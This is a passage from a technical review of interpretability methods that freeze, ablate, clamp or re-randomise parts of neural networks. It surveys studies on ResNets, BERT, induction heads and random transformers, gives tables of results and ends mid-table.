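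Shen and colleagues turned this into a training method. They froze the recurrent layers early in pretraining so that attention would learn retrieval first, then trained the whole model. Language models with up to a billion weights reached a lower loss this way than with ordinary training. The benefit came from changing what the attention and recurrent layers each learned to do, but someone who saw only that a temporary freeze had improved the model might conclude that training the recurrent layers made it worse.

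Compensation can also change what a network can do outside the measured task. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-14B to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as how much a character cares about a washing machine's noise. They then asked the model to state those preferences, which it had never been trained to do. When they trained adapters (small add-on weights) in all 40 layers, the model chose well but described the preferences badly. With adapters in only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it still chose well, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between the preferences behind its choices and the intended ones, and its descriptions were much more accurate. Looking only at the choices, an experimenter would have seen little effect from leaving out the later adapters, even though the model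 had apparently learned the preferences in a different place.

Ablating the component in the ordinary network controls for compensation. If freezing does no harm but ablation does, other components can learn its function but don't perform all of it in ordinary training. It also helps to measure the other components in both networks, as Shen and colleagues did.

Other components can also compensate for an ablated one, even without training. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes earlier work that found neurons in late MLPs that counteract the output of a particular attention head, and do so less when the head is ablated. Part of the behaviour then survives, which is another reason not to treat a small ablation effect as proof that a component does nothing.

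### Random weights can do harm

Freezing a component at random values prevents it from learning, but it also puts a random computation in the middle of the network, which the other components have to compensate for. A 2019 experiment by Zhang and colleagues separates these two effects in ResNets. Each residual block adds its output to its input, so the signal can still get through if a block is missing.

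The researchers did not freeze or remove the first block in each of the network's four stages, because that block changes the size of the image representation. They trained one network with all the other blocks frozen at their initial weights and another with those blocks removed. The table gives error rates in percent. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Network | Everything trained | One block reset (average) | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
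|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet50 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet101 | 8.53 | 8.87 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet152 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet | ResNet101 | 32.78 | 33.84 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet | ResNet152 | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

In ResNet50, freezing blocks raised the error more than removing them on both datasets. On ImageNet, freezing raised it by 9.6 points and removal by 6.8. The remaining 2.9 points are harm from the random blocks and don't measure whether trained blocks would have been useful. Without the last column, all 9.6 points would look like evidence that these blocks have to learn.

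In the deeper networks, by contrast, freezing and removal gave practically equal errors on CIFAR10, and on ImageNet the random blocks helped. ResNet152 had an error of 35.75% with them and 41.50% without. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the random projections and nonlinear steps in the frozen blocks, which give the trained layers more features to use. (The error after removal is the same for all three networks because they differ only in the number of blocks per stage, and removal leaves only the first block of each stage.) It is odd that 12 random blocks hurt ResNet50 while 46 helped ResNet152. The paper doesn't report how much the frozen networks' errors varied between runs, so ResNet50's result may be partly due to an unlucky run.

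The reset column averages the results of resetting one block at a time, while freezing and removal apply to all the blocks at once, so it doesn't show that resetting is gentler than freezing. When Zhang and colleagues reset all these blocks together in the deeper networks trained on CIFAR10, performance was far worse than when the same blocks had been frozen throughout training. The frozen networks had been able to adapt to their random blocks. Resetting every other block did much less damage.

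These networks were also weaker than they needed to be, because the main experiments left out weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over a batch. Adding both reduced ResNet50's ImageNet error from about 35% to 25.0%. The results are still a good warning about random blocks, but the effects may differ in size in networks trained in the usual way.

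Random layers can do even more damage without skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a block's input past it. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) froze the lowest layers of an eight-layer image classifier at random values. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. With three, the training loss failed to converge, and the researchers thought that other settings might have given a much better result. Because this training run failed, its near-chance accuracy doesn't show that a network with three random layers can't classify images.

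Another way to detect harm is to compare against a small network with no frozen part. Bektursun placed a frozen, randomly initialised six-layer transformer between trainable parts. On copying and addition, the system learned something but ended with a higher training loss than a recurrent network with a matched number of weights. On a third task, the loss stayed near 0.693, the loss from guessing between two equally likely answers. By contrast, *Reservoir Transformers* (2020) reports strong performance from transformers that alternate frozen random layers with trainable ones. In that arrangement, a trained layer is always nearby to use or correct a random layer's output, which may also explain why resetting every other block worked for Zhang and colleagues.

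The most informative control is to remove the component and train the network without it, where the architecture allows this. Repeating the experiment with several random draws of the weights, and adjusting their scale, shows whether the result depends on one bad starting point. In a deep transformer, another useful check is for collapsing representations, which spoiled the random transformer's results on addition.

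### Which random weights?

Zhang and colleagues called a layer *critical* if resetting it badly damaged the trained network, and *ambient* if it didn't. Later work turned this distinction into a scale. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, moved one component at a time along the straight line between its initial weights θ⁰ and its trained weights θᶠ:

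θ(α) = (1 − α)θ⁰ + αθᶠ

At α = 1 the component is fully trained, and at α = 0 it is reset. The researchers also added random noise of standard deviation σ to the weights. They defined

criticality = smallest value of α² × ‖θᶠ − θ⁰‖² / σ²

among the combinations of α and σ, each between 0 and 1, that keep the average training error below a chosen limit. Suppose that two components each moved a distance of 10 in training. If one still works at α = 0.1 with σ = 0.5, its criticality is at most 0.01 × 100 / 0.25 = 4. If the best combination for the other is α = 0.9 with σ = 0.1, its criticality is 0.81 × 100 / 0.01 = 8,100. The distance that a component's weights moved is therefore a poor guide to how much its learning matters, and Chatterji and colleagues found no difference in this distance between critical and non-critical components of a ResNet18.

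Since then, researchers have found that a layer's criticality depends on the training method as well as the architecture. Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues compared fifty ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images by different methods in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024). They replaced one layer's weights with random ones and measured how far the output probabilities changed, from about 0% for no effect to about 100% for a completely different output. No layer was dispensable in all fifty networks. One layer in the third stage averaged 36% but reached 95% in a network trained on images mixed with complex patterns. The first convolution and the final classifier were always critical.

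This changes what we can conclude from Zhang and colleagues' maps of critical layers, which came from a simple training procedure. A layer that doesn't matter in one ResNet-50 may be essential in another with the same architecture and training images. However, the measurements are noisy. Each is an average of three random draws, and the standard error was as high as 45% for a few layers in some networks.

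The choice of random weights also matters. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, compared returning a layer to its own initial weights with giving it new weights drawn from the same distribution. They tested 100 small networks that classify handwritten digits with an average accuracy of 96.8%, and Pythia-1B, a language model that predicts 47.7% of tokens correctly on Wikipedia text. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from changing one layer.

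| Network | Layer | Own initial weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | First | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| Digits | Second | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| Digits | Third to fifth | 1.4–1.9 | 86.6–87.4 |
| Digits | Sixth (output) | 7.0 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1B | Query, key and value weights | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Pythia-1B | Attention output weights | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Pythia-1B | First MLP matrix | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-1B | Second MLP matrix | 6.6 | 6.7 |

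In the digit networks, resetting the middle layers to their initial weights after training hardly hurt performance, but giving them new random weights reduced the networks to guessing. The other layers had evidently adapted to the middle layers' particular initial weights. It would therefore be wrong to call the middle layers idle, since they pass on the signal in a random form that the later layers have learned to use. To measure this dependence directly, one could freeze a layer at its initial weights during training and then replace them with other random weights.

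In Pythia-1B, the two kinds of random weights had nearly the same effect. Each attention and MLP component adds to the residual stream, so a bad component disturbs the signal without blocking it. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) similarly argues that skip connections and the scale of the initial weights keep transformers working after one MLP is re-initialised. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe Pythia's accuracy as typically preserved, which seems generous given that the model loses between a tenth and a third of its correct predictions.

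They also tested whether statistics of the weights alone could identify the layers that matter. The best-known statistic describes how the eigenvalues of a weight matrix are distributed. Its average rank correlation with accuracy after re-randomisation was 0.006 in a ResNet34 and −0.036 in a vision transformer. Identifying the layers that matter still requires running the network with the component changed.

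### Layers that learned together

Freezing a component at its trained values avoids random computations, but it can still make a good component look inadequate. Yosinski and colleagues discovered this while measuring how well layers transfer from one task to another. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two groups of 500, A and B, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer network on each group. They then copied the first n layers of a trained network, froze them, and trained the layers above on B, starting from random weights.

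The transfer test froze layers from the network trained on A, and the control froze layers from the network trained on B. The control's frozen layers had already supported 62.5% accuracy on the same classes, and only the upper layers had to be relearned.

With one or two frozen layers, the control network matched the original, but with three to six it did worse. The drop in performance was largest at four and five, had nearly disappeared at six, and was gone at seven, when there was little left to relearn. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the drop to *fragile co-adaptation*, meaning that neighbouring layers had learned features that depended on each other, and retraining only the upper layers couldn't recover features that worked with the frozen ones.

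The frozen layers contained what the task required, since putting the original upper layers back would have restored the accuracy of 62.5%. The freezing effect for the best possible weights is therefore zero or close to it, and accuracy dropped because training didn't find those weights. When the researchers repeated the control without freezing the copied layers, accuracy returned to about the original level.

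Accuracy on B fell when layers were transferred from the A network, starting at the third layer. At layers three to five, most of the drop came from broken co-adaptation, and specialisation in A's classes dominated only at layers six and seven. Without these controls, the whole drop would look like evidence of specialisation. Accuracy also fell further when the two tasks were less alike. At the last layer tested, it was 8 percentage points below the original for random splits and 25 points below for a split between man-made and natural objects.

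The experiment is old and its network had no skip connections, so fragile co-adaptation may be weaker in current architectures. The control is still needed because a harder optimisation problem and an unsuitable component produce the same result.

The starting values also affect how closely the frozen and ordinary networks resemble each other. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) evaluated networks on the straight line between the weights of two trained networks. Performance stayed high along the whole line when both networks had been fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but fell sharply in the middle when both had been trained from random weights, even the same random weights. The paper did not test freezing, but its results suggest that a freezing experiment that starts from pretrained values usually compares similar networks, while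 one that starts from random values may compare networks that solve the task quite differently.

### Frozen weights with changing inputs

The experiment with invented facts showed that freezing attention weights doesn't preserve a model's behaviour if the inputs to attention change. *What Should We Freeze?* also tested cutting the connections through which changes could reach a frozen part. The researchers took an image classifier trained on everyday objects and trained it further to read house numbers, while freezing a core of units that contributed strongly to the original task. In one version, they removed all connections from trainable units into the core but let the trainable units keep using the core's outputs.

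With 70% of the units frozen and the connections cut, the network kept 57% accuracy on the old task and reached about 81% on the new one. Without the cuts, the carefully chosen core protected the old task no better than a random core when 40% of the units were frozen, and less well when 70% were. The frozen weights were the same with and without the cuts, so their values alone don't determine what the core contributes.

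Cutting connections is much harder in a transformer, because every component reads from the residual stream and most also write to it. The paper's alternative is to freeze the weights whose changes would disturb the network most. If a layer computes y = Wx and training changes the weight from input j to output i by δ, then y_i changes by δx_j. If all changes have about the same size and independent signs, their cross terms cancel on average, which leaves the score

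drift-value = r_i² × average of x_j²

where r_i measures how strongly output i affects what follows. With equal r_i, a weight whose input is typically 3 scores 9, and one whose input is typically 0.5 scores 0.25. Freezing the first weight prevents 36 times as much expected disturbance.

The researchers tried this on a vision transformer that they trained to recognise three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 73% before the new training, and fell to 10% with only attention frozen and to 44% when they also froze the 35% of MLP weights with the highest drift-values. When they froze the whole original network and added units for the new task, image accuracy was 72.5%. Freezing part of a transformer therefore protects old behaviour only partially, even with well-chosen weights.

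The same problem affects tests of which components have to learn, as with the induction heads in Frozen-QK. An experimenter can find out whether a frozen component's behaviour had to change by comparing its activations on the same examples before and after training, or by holding them fixed.

### Matching the two training runs

Freezing a component reduces the number of trainable weights and may also change the best learning rate and the training time needed. Any of these changes can affect the results for reasons unrelated to the component's function.

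To control for the number of trainable weights, researchers can freeze an equally large set chosen at random. When *What Should We Freeze?* taught Qwen3-1.7B its invented facts, the score on the worst of the three general tests was 0.356 with only attention frozen. Also freezing a random 35% of the MLP weights raised it to 0.426, and choosing the same number by drift-value raised it to 0.502. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from having fewer trainable weights, regardless of which ones were frozen. Atkinson and colleagues' adapters also had fewer trainable weights when they were in fewer layers. A separate control showed that this number alone didn't explain the more accurate descriptions.

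The learning rate can matter as much as the freeze. In the house-number experiment, the network with a protected core of 40% kept only 18.5% accuracy on the old task, while a network with nothing frozen kept 32.6% when trained at one twentieth of the learning rate. A comparison at a single learning rate would not have shown this simpler way to preserve old behaviour. The fairest procedure is to tune the learning rate separately for each version and report both what it learned and what it kept.

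Training length can even reverse a conclusion. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports how many steps a two-layer transformer needed to learn various tasks when one layer was frozen for only the first 1,000 steps. Addition took 19,500 steps in ordinary training, 11,500 when the input layer was frozen and 33,500 when the output layer was frozen. An experimenter who stopped at 15,000 steps would find that only the network with the frozen input layer had learned to add. At 25,000 steps, the output layer would seem to need early training. At 40,000, neither freeze would seem to matter. With a different random seed, both freezes delayed addition, so even the direction of the input layer's effect depended on the seed.

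Extra training can also look like a benefit of transferred weights. Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from a network trained on image set A into a new network, then trained the whole new network on image set B. Its accuracy was on average 1.6 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on B. But the copied layers had already trained for 450,000 steps on A before another 450,000 on B, so the researchers also compared these networks with others whose copied layers had trained for the same total number of steps, all on B. The advantage was still 1.4 points, so most of it came from having learned A.

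Li and colleagues closely matched the runs they used to compare frozen and trainable attention patterns. Both runs started from the same half-trained model, with the same selected heads, optimiser state and order of training data, and the comparison was repeated with three pretraining seeds. Such matching is possible only when the freeze begins partway through training, but experiments that freeze from the start can still use the same initial weights and data order for both runs.

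The table lists the main errors with the direction in which each one pushes the result.

| Source of error | Direction of bias | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | The component seems less important than it is in the ordinary network | Ablate it in the ordinary network; measure what other components do in both networks |
| Harmful random weights | Learning in the component seems more necessary than it is | Remove the component and retrain; use several random draws |
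| Broken co-adaptation | Trained weights seem less suitable than they are | Freeze them on their original task; repeat with the same starting weights unfrozen |
| Changing inputs | The component's behaviour seems to have stayed fixed | Compare activations before and after training; clamp them or cut the incoming connections |
| Fewer trainable weights | Either direction | Freeze a random set of the same size |
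| Unsuitable learning rate | Either direction | Tune each version separately; include a low learning rate with nothing frozen |
| Training stopped too early | Either direction | Train until the results level off; use several seeds |

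## Is a part that matters during learning also needed afterwards?

A component that has to learn may have finished its work long before training ends. Freezing it for a whole run can't show this, and ablating it at the end shows only what the finished network depends on. Three claims about a structure, such as an attention head with a particular pattern or a group of neurons, therefore need separate evidence:

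1. The structure is present at some point in training.
2. The finished network needs it.
3. The network needed it to learn the task.

Researchers often save copies of the weights during training, called *checkpoints*, and run the same probe on each. The results show when a property becomes decodable and sometimes when it fades, like the slow decline in lexical identity that Li and Subramani found. But if a property becomes decodable just before the network improves at a task, probing alone can't show whether the property caused the improvement or one change in the weights produced both.

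Even the first claim holds only for the checkpoints tested. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to write out intermediate steps before answering symbolic questions. Early in training, the models often answered correctly while skipping or contradicting the steps. This mismatch mostly disappeared with further training, so results from a single early checkpoint would not have described the later models.

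### Neurons that matter in the first epoch

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tested all three claims on one structure. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and measured how strongly each neuron (here, one channel of a layer) favours a single class:

selectivity = (average for favourite class − average for the rest) / (sum of the two averages)

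A neuron with an average activation of 3 for the class it responds to most and 1 for the others has a selectivity of 0.5. In the early and middle stages of the network, average selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and fell over the next few. In the last stage, it stayed high.

Removing the most selective neurons from the early and middle stages of the finished network did less damage than removing random ones. Removing them at checkpoints from the first few epochs did more damage than removing them later, but still less than removing random neurons.

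Ranadive and colleagues tested whether the network needed selective neurons to learn. They penalized selectivity by adding 20 times the average selectivity of the early and middle stages to the loss. Accuracy was lower throughout training when the penalty applied from the start, but the network did almost as well as one trained without it when the penalty began after one to five epochs. They conclude that early selectivity is essential to successful training.

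"Essential" is too strong, because a result in their appendix shows that the network slowly recovered when they lifted the penalty after the first few epochs, though this took more than 20 epochs. So the network can do without selective neurons only early or only late, and lasting harm comes only from suppressing them throughout training. The penalty was also very large. An average selectivity of 0.35 would add 7 to the loss, about as much as the entire loss from guessing among 1,000 classes (about 6.9). During the first few epochs, the penalty also made the network predict some classes too often. Some of the harm may therefore come from a disrupted start rather than from the missing neurons.

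### Many heads for one job

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, which trains on a laptop in about seven minutes. The network receives two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matches one of the first two. It has to output the matching image's label, so for A 0 B 1 A the answer is 0. The researchers drew new labels for every sequence, so the network can't memorise them and has to look up the answer in the sequence, as an induction head does.

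For a long stretch of training, the network was right half the time because it had learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence but not to tell which was correct. Then the loss fell abruptly to almost zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%. At the same time, heads in the second layer began to attend more to the correct label than to the other.

All eight second-layer heads did this to some degree. Removing any one of them from the finished network made almost no difference, except for the strongest, Head 3, whose removal lowered performance by about one percentage point. By this test none of the heads matters much, but Head 3 reached 98% when it was the only second-layer head left, and Head 2 reached 75%. The network did well without Head 3 because the other seven heads together did about as well as Head 3 by itself.

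The first layer had the same redundancy. Three of its heads attended to the previous token, but only one seemed important when the researchers removed them one at a time. When they instead kept only one at a time, they found that each of the three could support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

Singh and colleagues then trained the network from scratch eight times, each time with a different second-layer head as the only active one in that layer. All eight versions learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full network. So no particular second-layer head was necessary for learning, but the extra heads made it faster.

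Head 3 learned fastest alone, which may be why it became the strongest in the full network. The other heads developed in a different order in the full network than they did alone. Head 1 was second to develop in the full network but third slowest alone, so its progress probably depended on the other heads. The later heads may learn to correct Head 3's mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. On the 1,553 sequences that Head 3 got wrong by itself, Head 5 scored 56%, below its overall 65%.

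Whole circuits can be interchangeable too. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes three induction circuits that compete during the training of a three-layer transformer with one head per layer. The study tracked the parts of each circuit across 12 runs with different random seeds and identified which circuit had won by which parts grew together. Finding one of these circuits in a trained network therefore doesn't show that the task requires it.

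### Clamping a network while it learns

Redundancy doesn't explain why the loss fell so suddenly. Singh and colleagues suspected that several parts had to work together before any of them could help much. Their simplified model has three vectors, a, b and c, whose product must match a target. If each is a single number and the target is 1, the loss is

loss = ½(1 − abc)²

and gradient descent changes a at the rate (1 − abc)bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is only about 0.01, because a can't reduce the loss much while b and c are small. The same goes for b and c. If b and c are already at 1, the rate is 1 − a, or 0.9 at the start, and a closes a constant proportion of the remaining gap in each unit of time. For very small steps, the times work out as follows.

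| Held at 1 throughout | Time until a = 0.5 | Time until a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| c | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| b and c | 0.6 | 2.2 |

When no part is frozen, the loss drops by only 23% in the first 8.1 units of time, but 1.4 units later it is 93% below its starting value.

Checkpoints from this model can also make a part seem hard to learn when it isn't. Suppose an experimenter takes the value of a from each checkpoint of the ordinary run and sets b and c to 1 only for the measurement. The measurement still changes suddenly, because a stays below 0.5 for 8.1 units and then climbs quickly. But a was slow only because b and c were small while it was learning. When b and c are held at 1 throughout training, a learns smoothly.

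Singh and colleagues did the same to the transformer by clamping activations during training. They focused on the circuit through Head 3. To clamp matching, for example, they fixed the head's attention entirely on the correct label, so the network only had to learn to copy that label to the output. To clamp copying, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the output scores.

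| Clamped | Still to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The first layer's whole contribution | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a fall over about 75,000 iterations |
| Matching, including the first layer's part in it | Copying | Smooth |
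| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to smooth |

A plateau followed by a sharp fall suggests that the network still has to learn at least two interacting parts. The researchers therefore divided the circuit into three subcircuits: the first layer's link to the previous token, the induction head's matching, and its copying of the label to the output. Earlier work had focused on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy.

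Further experiments supported the division. Using more kinds of characters slowed only matching, and using more labels slowed only copying. Either change delayed the sudden fall in the full network. An experimenter who clamped only the first layer would have seen a delay in both cases, with no sign that the causes differed.

Clamping also has drawbacks. The first-layer clamp supplied the information for matching and copying separately, whereas an ordinary first layer adds the two together in the residual stream. The researchers acknowledge that this made the task somewhat easier. The rest of the network can also adapt to a clamp in unexpected ways. When the researchers forced a head to attend only to the *wrong* label, the network still learned smoothly, by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one. Fast learning under a clamp therefore doesn't prove that an ordinary network would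 learn the same circuit.

### Why the final weights were not enough

Singh and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler way to supply a finished first layer, freezing it at its final weights, and explain in an appendix why this wasn't sufficient. They trained three networks from different random seeds, all of which learned induction circuits. They then started a new second layer from the first seed and trained it on top of each finished first layer in turn. It learned far faster with the first layer from its own seed than with either of the others.

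The reason is that a layer can do the same job with many different weights. Suppose one trained first layer puts a signal s in the first of two coordinates, and another puts it in the second. Both carry the signal perfectly, but a second layer with initial weights of (0.3, 0.01) receives 0.3s from the former and 0.01s from the latter. The gradient for later weights therefore starts 30 times as large in the first case. A first layer from the same seed had presumably learned to put its signals in coordinates where those initial weights were large enough to pick them up.

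Freezing a layer at its final weights therefore tests both whether the layer does its job and whether its output suits the layers still being trained. Yosinski and colleagues found a similar problem with co-adapted layers in image networks. Clamping activations avoids this problem because it fixes the result of a computation, such as which token a head attends to, without fixing the weights that produce it.

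### A strategy that appears and fades

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues later changed the task so that each of the 12,800 kinds of character always had the same label in training. Every sequence still included a labelled example of the kind the network had to label, so the network could either copy the label from the example or remember it from training. To find out which it was doing, they swapped the two labels in test sequences and checked whether it gave the swapped label, which indicates copying, or the original, which indicates memory.

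The network first learned to copy, then gradually stopped. It ended with a hybrid strategy of remembering which label belonged to the character and looking for that label in the sequence. If the label wasn't there, it did hardly better than chance.

The network kept using much the same second-layer induction heads after its strategy changed. When the researchers put the final second layer and output matrix into earlier checkpoints, behaviour barely changed at any checkpoint after the initial plateau. The change was in the first layer, whose heads attended to the previous token while the network was copying and later attended to their own position.

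Copying dominated for a time during training, but the finished network didn't rely on it and hadn't needed it to learn the hybrid strategy. When Singh and colleagues disabled copying by preventing first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, the network still learned that strategy.

Instead, parts of the hybrid strategy helped the network learn to copy. Training on sequences with random labels, which only copying can solve, stalled on a long plateau. Learning was quick when the researchers froze the second layer and output matrix at the final weights of the network that had ended with the hybrid strategy. (They call this clamping too, but it is freezing in the sense used here.) This worked despite the earlier trouble with final weights, perhaps because the first layer could adapt its output to the frozen second layer.

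That network had copied for a while, so its second layer might have been left over from copying. To rule this out, the researchers took second layers from a run whose data allowed only the hybrid strategy. Layers taken between about 10 and 32 million training sequences made it possible to learn copying, but earlier and later ones did not. Someone who tested only the final weights from that run would have wrongly concluded that learning the hybrid strategy can't help with copying.

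### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied some of the heads in BERT, a full-size language model, that attend mostly between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object. They measured this *syntactic attention* by picking the best head for each kind of grammatical link and counting how often the word it attended to most was the right one. The score jumped between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, during a steep fall in the loss. Soon afterward, accuracy rose on BLiMP, a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

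The order of events suggests that syntactic attention led to grammatical ability, but a comparison of finished models doesn't support this. Across 25 BERT models trained from different seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between syntactic attention and either BLiMP accuracy or loss. (The R² values they print, −317 and −2,821, are impossible for an ordinary fitted line, so the scatter plots are better evidence.)

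They also had doubts about ablation. Earlier experiments had shown that removing syntactic heads from a finished model did more damage than removing other heads, but this can happen even if the syntactic heads no longer serve a purpose. Suppose a head adds 3 to some activation and a later layer subtracts 3. The two cancel, so the head has no net effect on the result, but removing it leaves an error of −3.

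The researchers therefore intervened during training, with the loss

loss = prediction loss + λ × sum over linked words of their attention to each other

where each term uses the largest attention weight in any head or layer. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers trained each model further.

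| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training lowered grammatical accuracy from 0.74 to 0.67. Guessing would score 0.5, so the suppressed model kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over chance. Chen and colleagues take the result as proof that syntactic attention is necessary for developing grammatical abilities, but it shows this for part of the ability at most. They also say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it lost.

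The lack of correlation across seeds doesn't contradict this result. All 25 models had learned syntactic attention, so comparing them shows only whether having somewhat more of it helps. Promoting it didn't help either, as BLiMP scores didn't improve and prediction loss was much higher. Suppression shows what happens when a model has very little. We would expect both results if a model needs only a certain amount.

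Suppressing syntactic attention for just the first 3,000 steps improved the prediction loss slightly, from 1.77 to 1.75, and syntactic attention then developed sooner and more strongly than usual. The researchers suggest that it normally competes with another strategy, which seems to use more distant context, and that a brief delay lets the model learn both. The advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Models did worst when the suppression ended at around 6,000 steps, while the other strategy was emerging. When the suppression lasted much longer, the usual jump in syntactic attention never came, even after the suppression ended.

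A serious objection to these experiments is that a penalty added to the loss can disturb more than its target. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general. This seems to have happened, since the nearest words no longer received most of the attention in the suppressed model. That model's weaker grammar might therefore come from poorer use of local context.

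Chen and colleagues reply that they aimed the penalty as narrowly as they could. They also point out that grammatical ability always appeared after syntactic attention, even when they shifted when syntactic attention emerged. But they accept that the real cause may be something closely associated with syntactic attention. A general ability to use nearby words could be one such cause. A useful control would be to penalise attention between unlinked words that are equally far apart. If grammatical ability fell just as much, syntactic links would not be the explanation.

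### When do layers settle?

Freezing can also test when a component has learned enough. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) first compared each layer's activations during training with its activations at the end. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, takes two sets of activations on the same inputs, either from two layers or from one layer at two times. It keeps the directions that account for 99% of the variation in each set, finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the two, and averages the correlations. A score of 1 means that the two sets carry the same linear information, even if they arrange it differently.

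In a convolutional network and a ResNet trained on CIFAR10, the layers nearest the input generally approached their final form first, though the very top layers were an exception. This evidence, still from checkpoints, shows that the lower layers had nearly stopped changing, but the small changes that remained might have been important.

Raghu and colleagues tested this with *freeze training*, freezing the layers one at a time from the bottom up at regular intervals. In a ten-layer network, the first layer would stop learning after 10% of training, the second after 20%, and so on. Frozen layers at the bottom need no gradients, so if every layer needed the same amount of computation, this would save about 45% of the backward pass. On average over ten runs, both networks also classified new images more accurately than with ordinary training. They liken the effect to early stopping, with a different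 stopping point for each layer.

The later changes in the lower layers were therefore unnecessary and perhaps slightly harmful. Freeze training doesn't show exactly when each layer had learned enough, because a layer frozen at 40% of training might have been ready at 10%. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary when one layer is frozen while the others train as usual. Freeze training also doesn't show that the lower layers needed their early training. Testing that would require freezing them from the start.

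## Can the tests tell an ability that was never learned from one that is not used?

A network that fails on some inputs may never have learned the ability they require, or it may have learned it but give it too little weight in the answer. To distinguish these cases, researchers often freeze most of the network, train a small part of it on the task and see whether the failures disappear. Success doesn't show that the frozen part already had the ability, because the small part also learns during this training, and how much it can learn depends on where it sits in the network. Random transformers show this clearly because their attention and MLP weights are frozen at their initial values and so have learned nothing.

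### One random network, two results

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained two-layer random transformers on four tasks. In modular addition, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 198 and has to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 199, so 150 and 60 give 11. The researchers held out 5% of all number pairs for testing. In retrieval, the network receives up to 30 marker-value pairs, followed by one of the markers, and has to output the matching value. The other two tasks are adding ten-digit numbers and judging whether a string of brackets balances.

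The table gives the median test accuracy over ten random starts. Width is the number of entries in each position's vector.

| What trains | Width | Modular addition | Retrieval | Decimal addition | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output matrix only | 1,024 | 0.4% | 17.7% | 27.3% | 92.3% |
| Embeddings only | 1,024 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Embeddings and output matrix | 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
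| Embeddings and output matrix | 16 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 26.6% | 87.3% |
| Everything | 16 | 97.2% | 12.0% | 67.5% | 100% |

Training only the output matrix amounts to fitting a linear probe to an untrained network. On modular addition, the probe did no better on new pairs than guessing, which would score 0.5%. It got 47.9% of the training pairs right, so it had memorised nearly half of them without learning anything that carried over. On retrieval, the probe scored 17.7%, while picking one of the values in the sequence at random would score about 14%. Zhong and Andreas got the same 17.7% from a transformer that can't look anything up because its attention only adds up all the tokens so far.

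The untrained network does both tasks perfectly with the same kind of frozen layers and trainable embeddings, although the probe results suggest it can do neither.

### How embeddings can bring out a computation

Zhong and Andreas propose *subspace selection* as the explanation. A wide random network transforms vectors differently in different parts of its activation space. Training moves the token embeddings into a small part of that space where the frozen layers happen to perform the right calculation, and it adjusts the output matrix to decode the result.

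Suppose, for example, that two tokens, A and B, each have a single number as their embedding. A frozen layer adds the embeddings of two input tokens to get s, and its two hidden units compute max(0, s) and max(0, −s). The task is to say whether the two input tokens are the same. The table shows the hidden units' activations.

| Embeddings | A and A | A and B | B and B |
|---|---|---|---|
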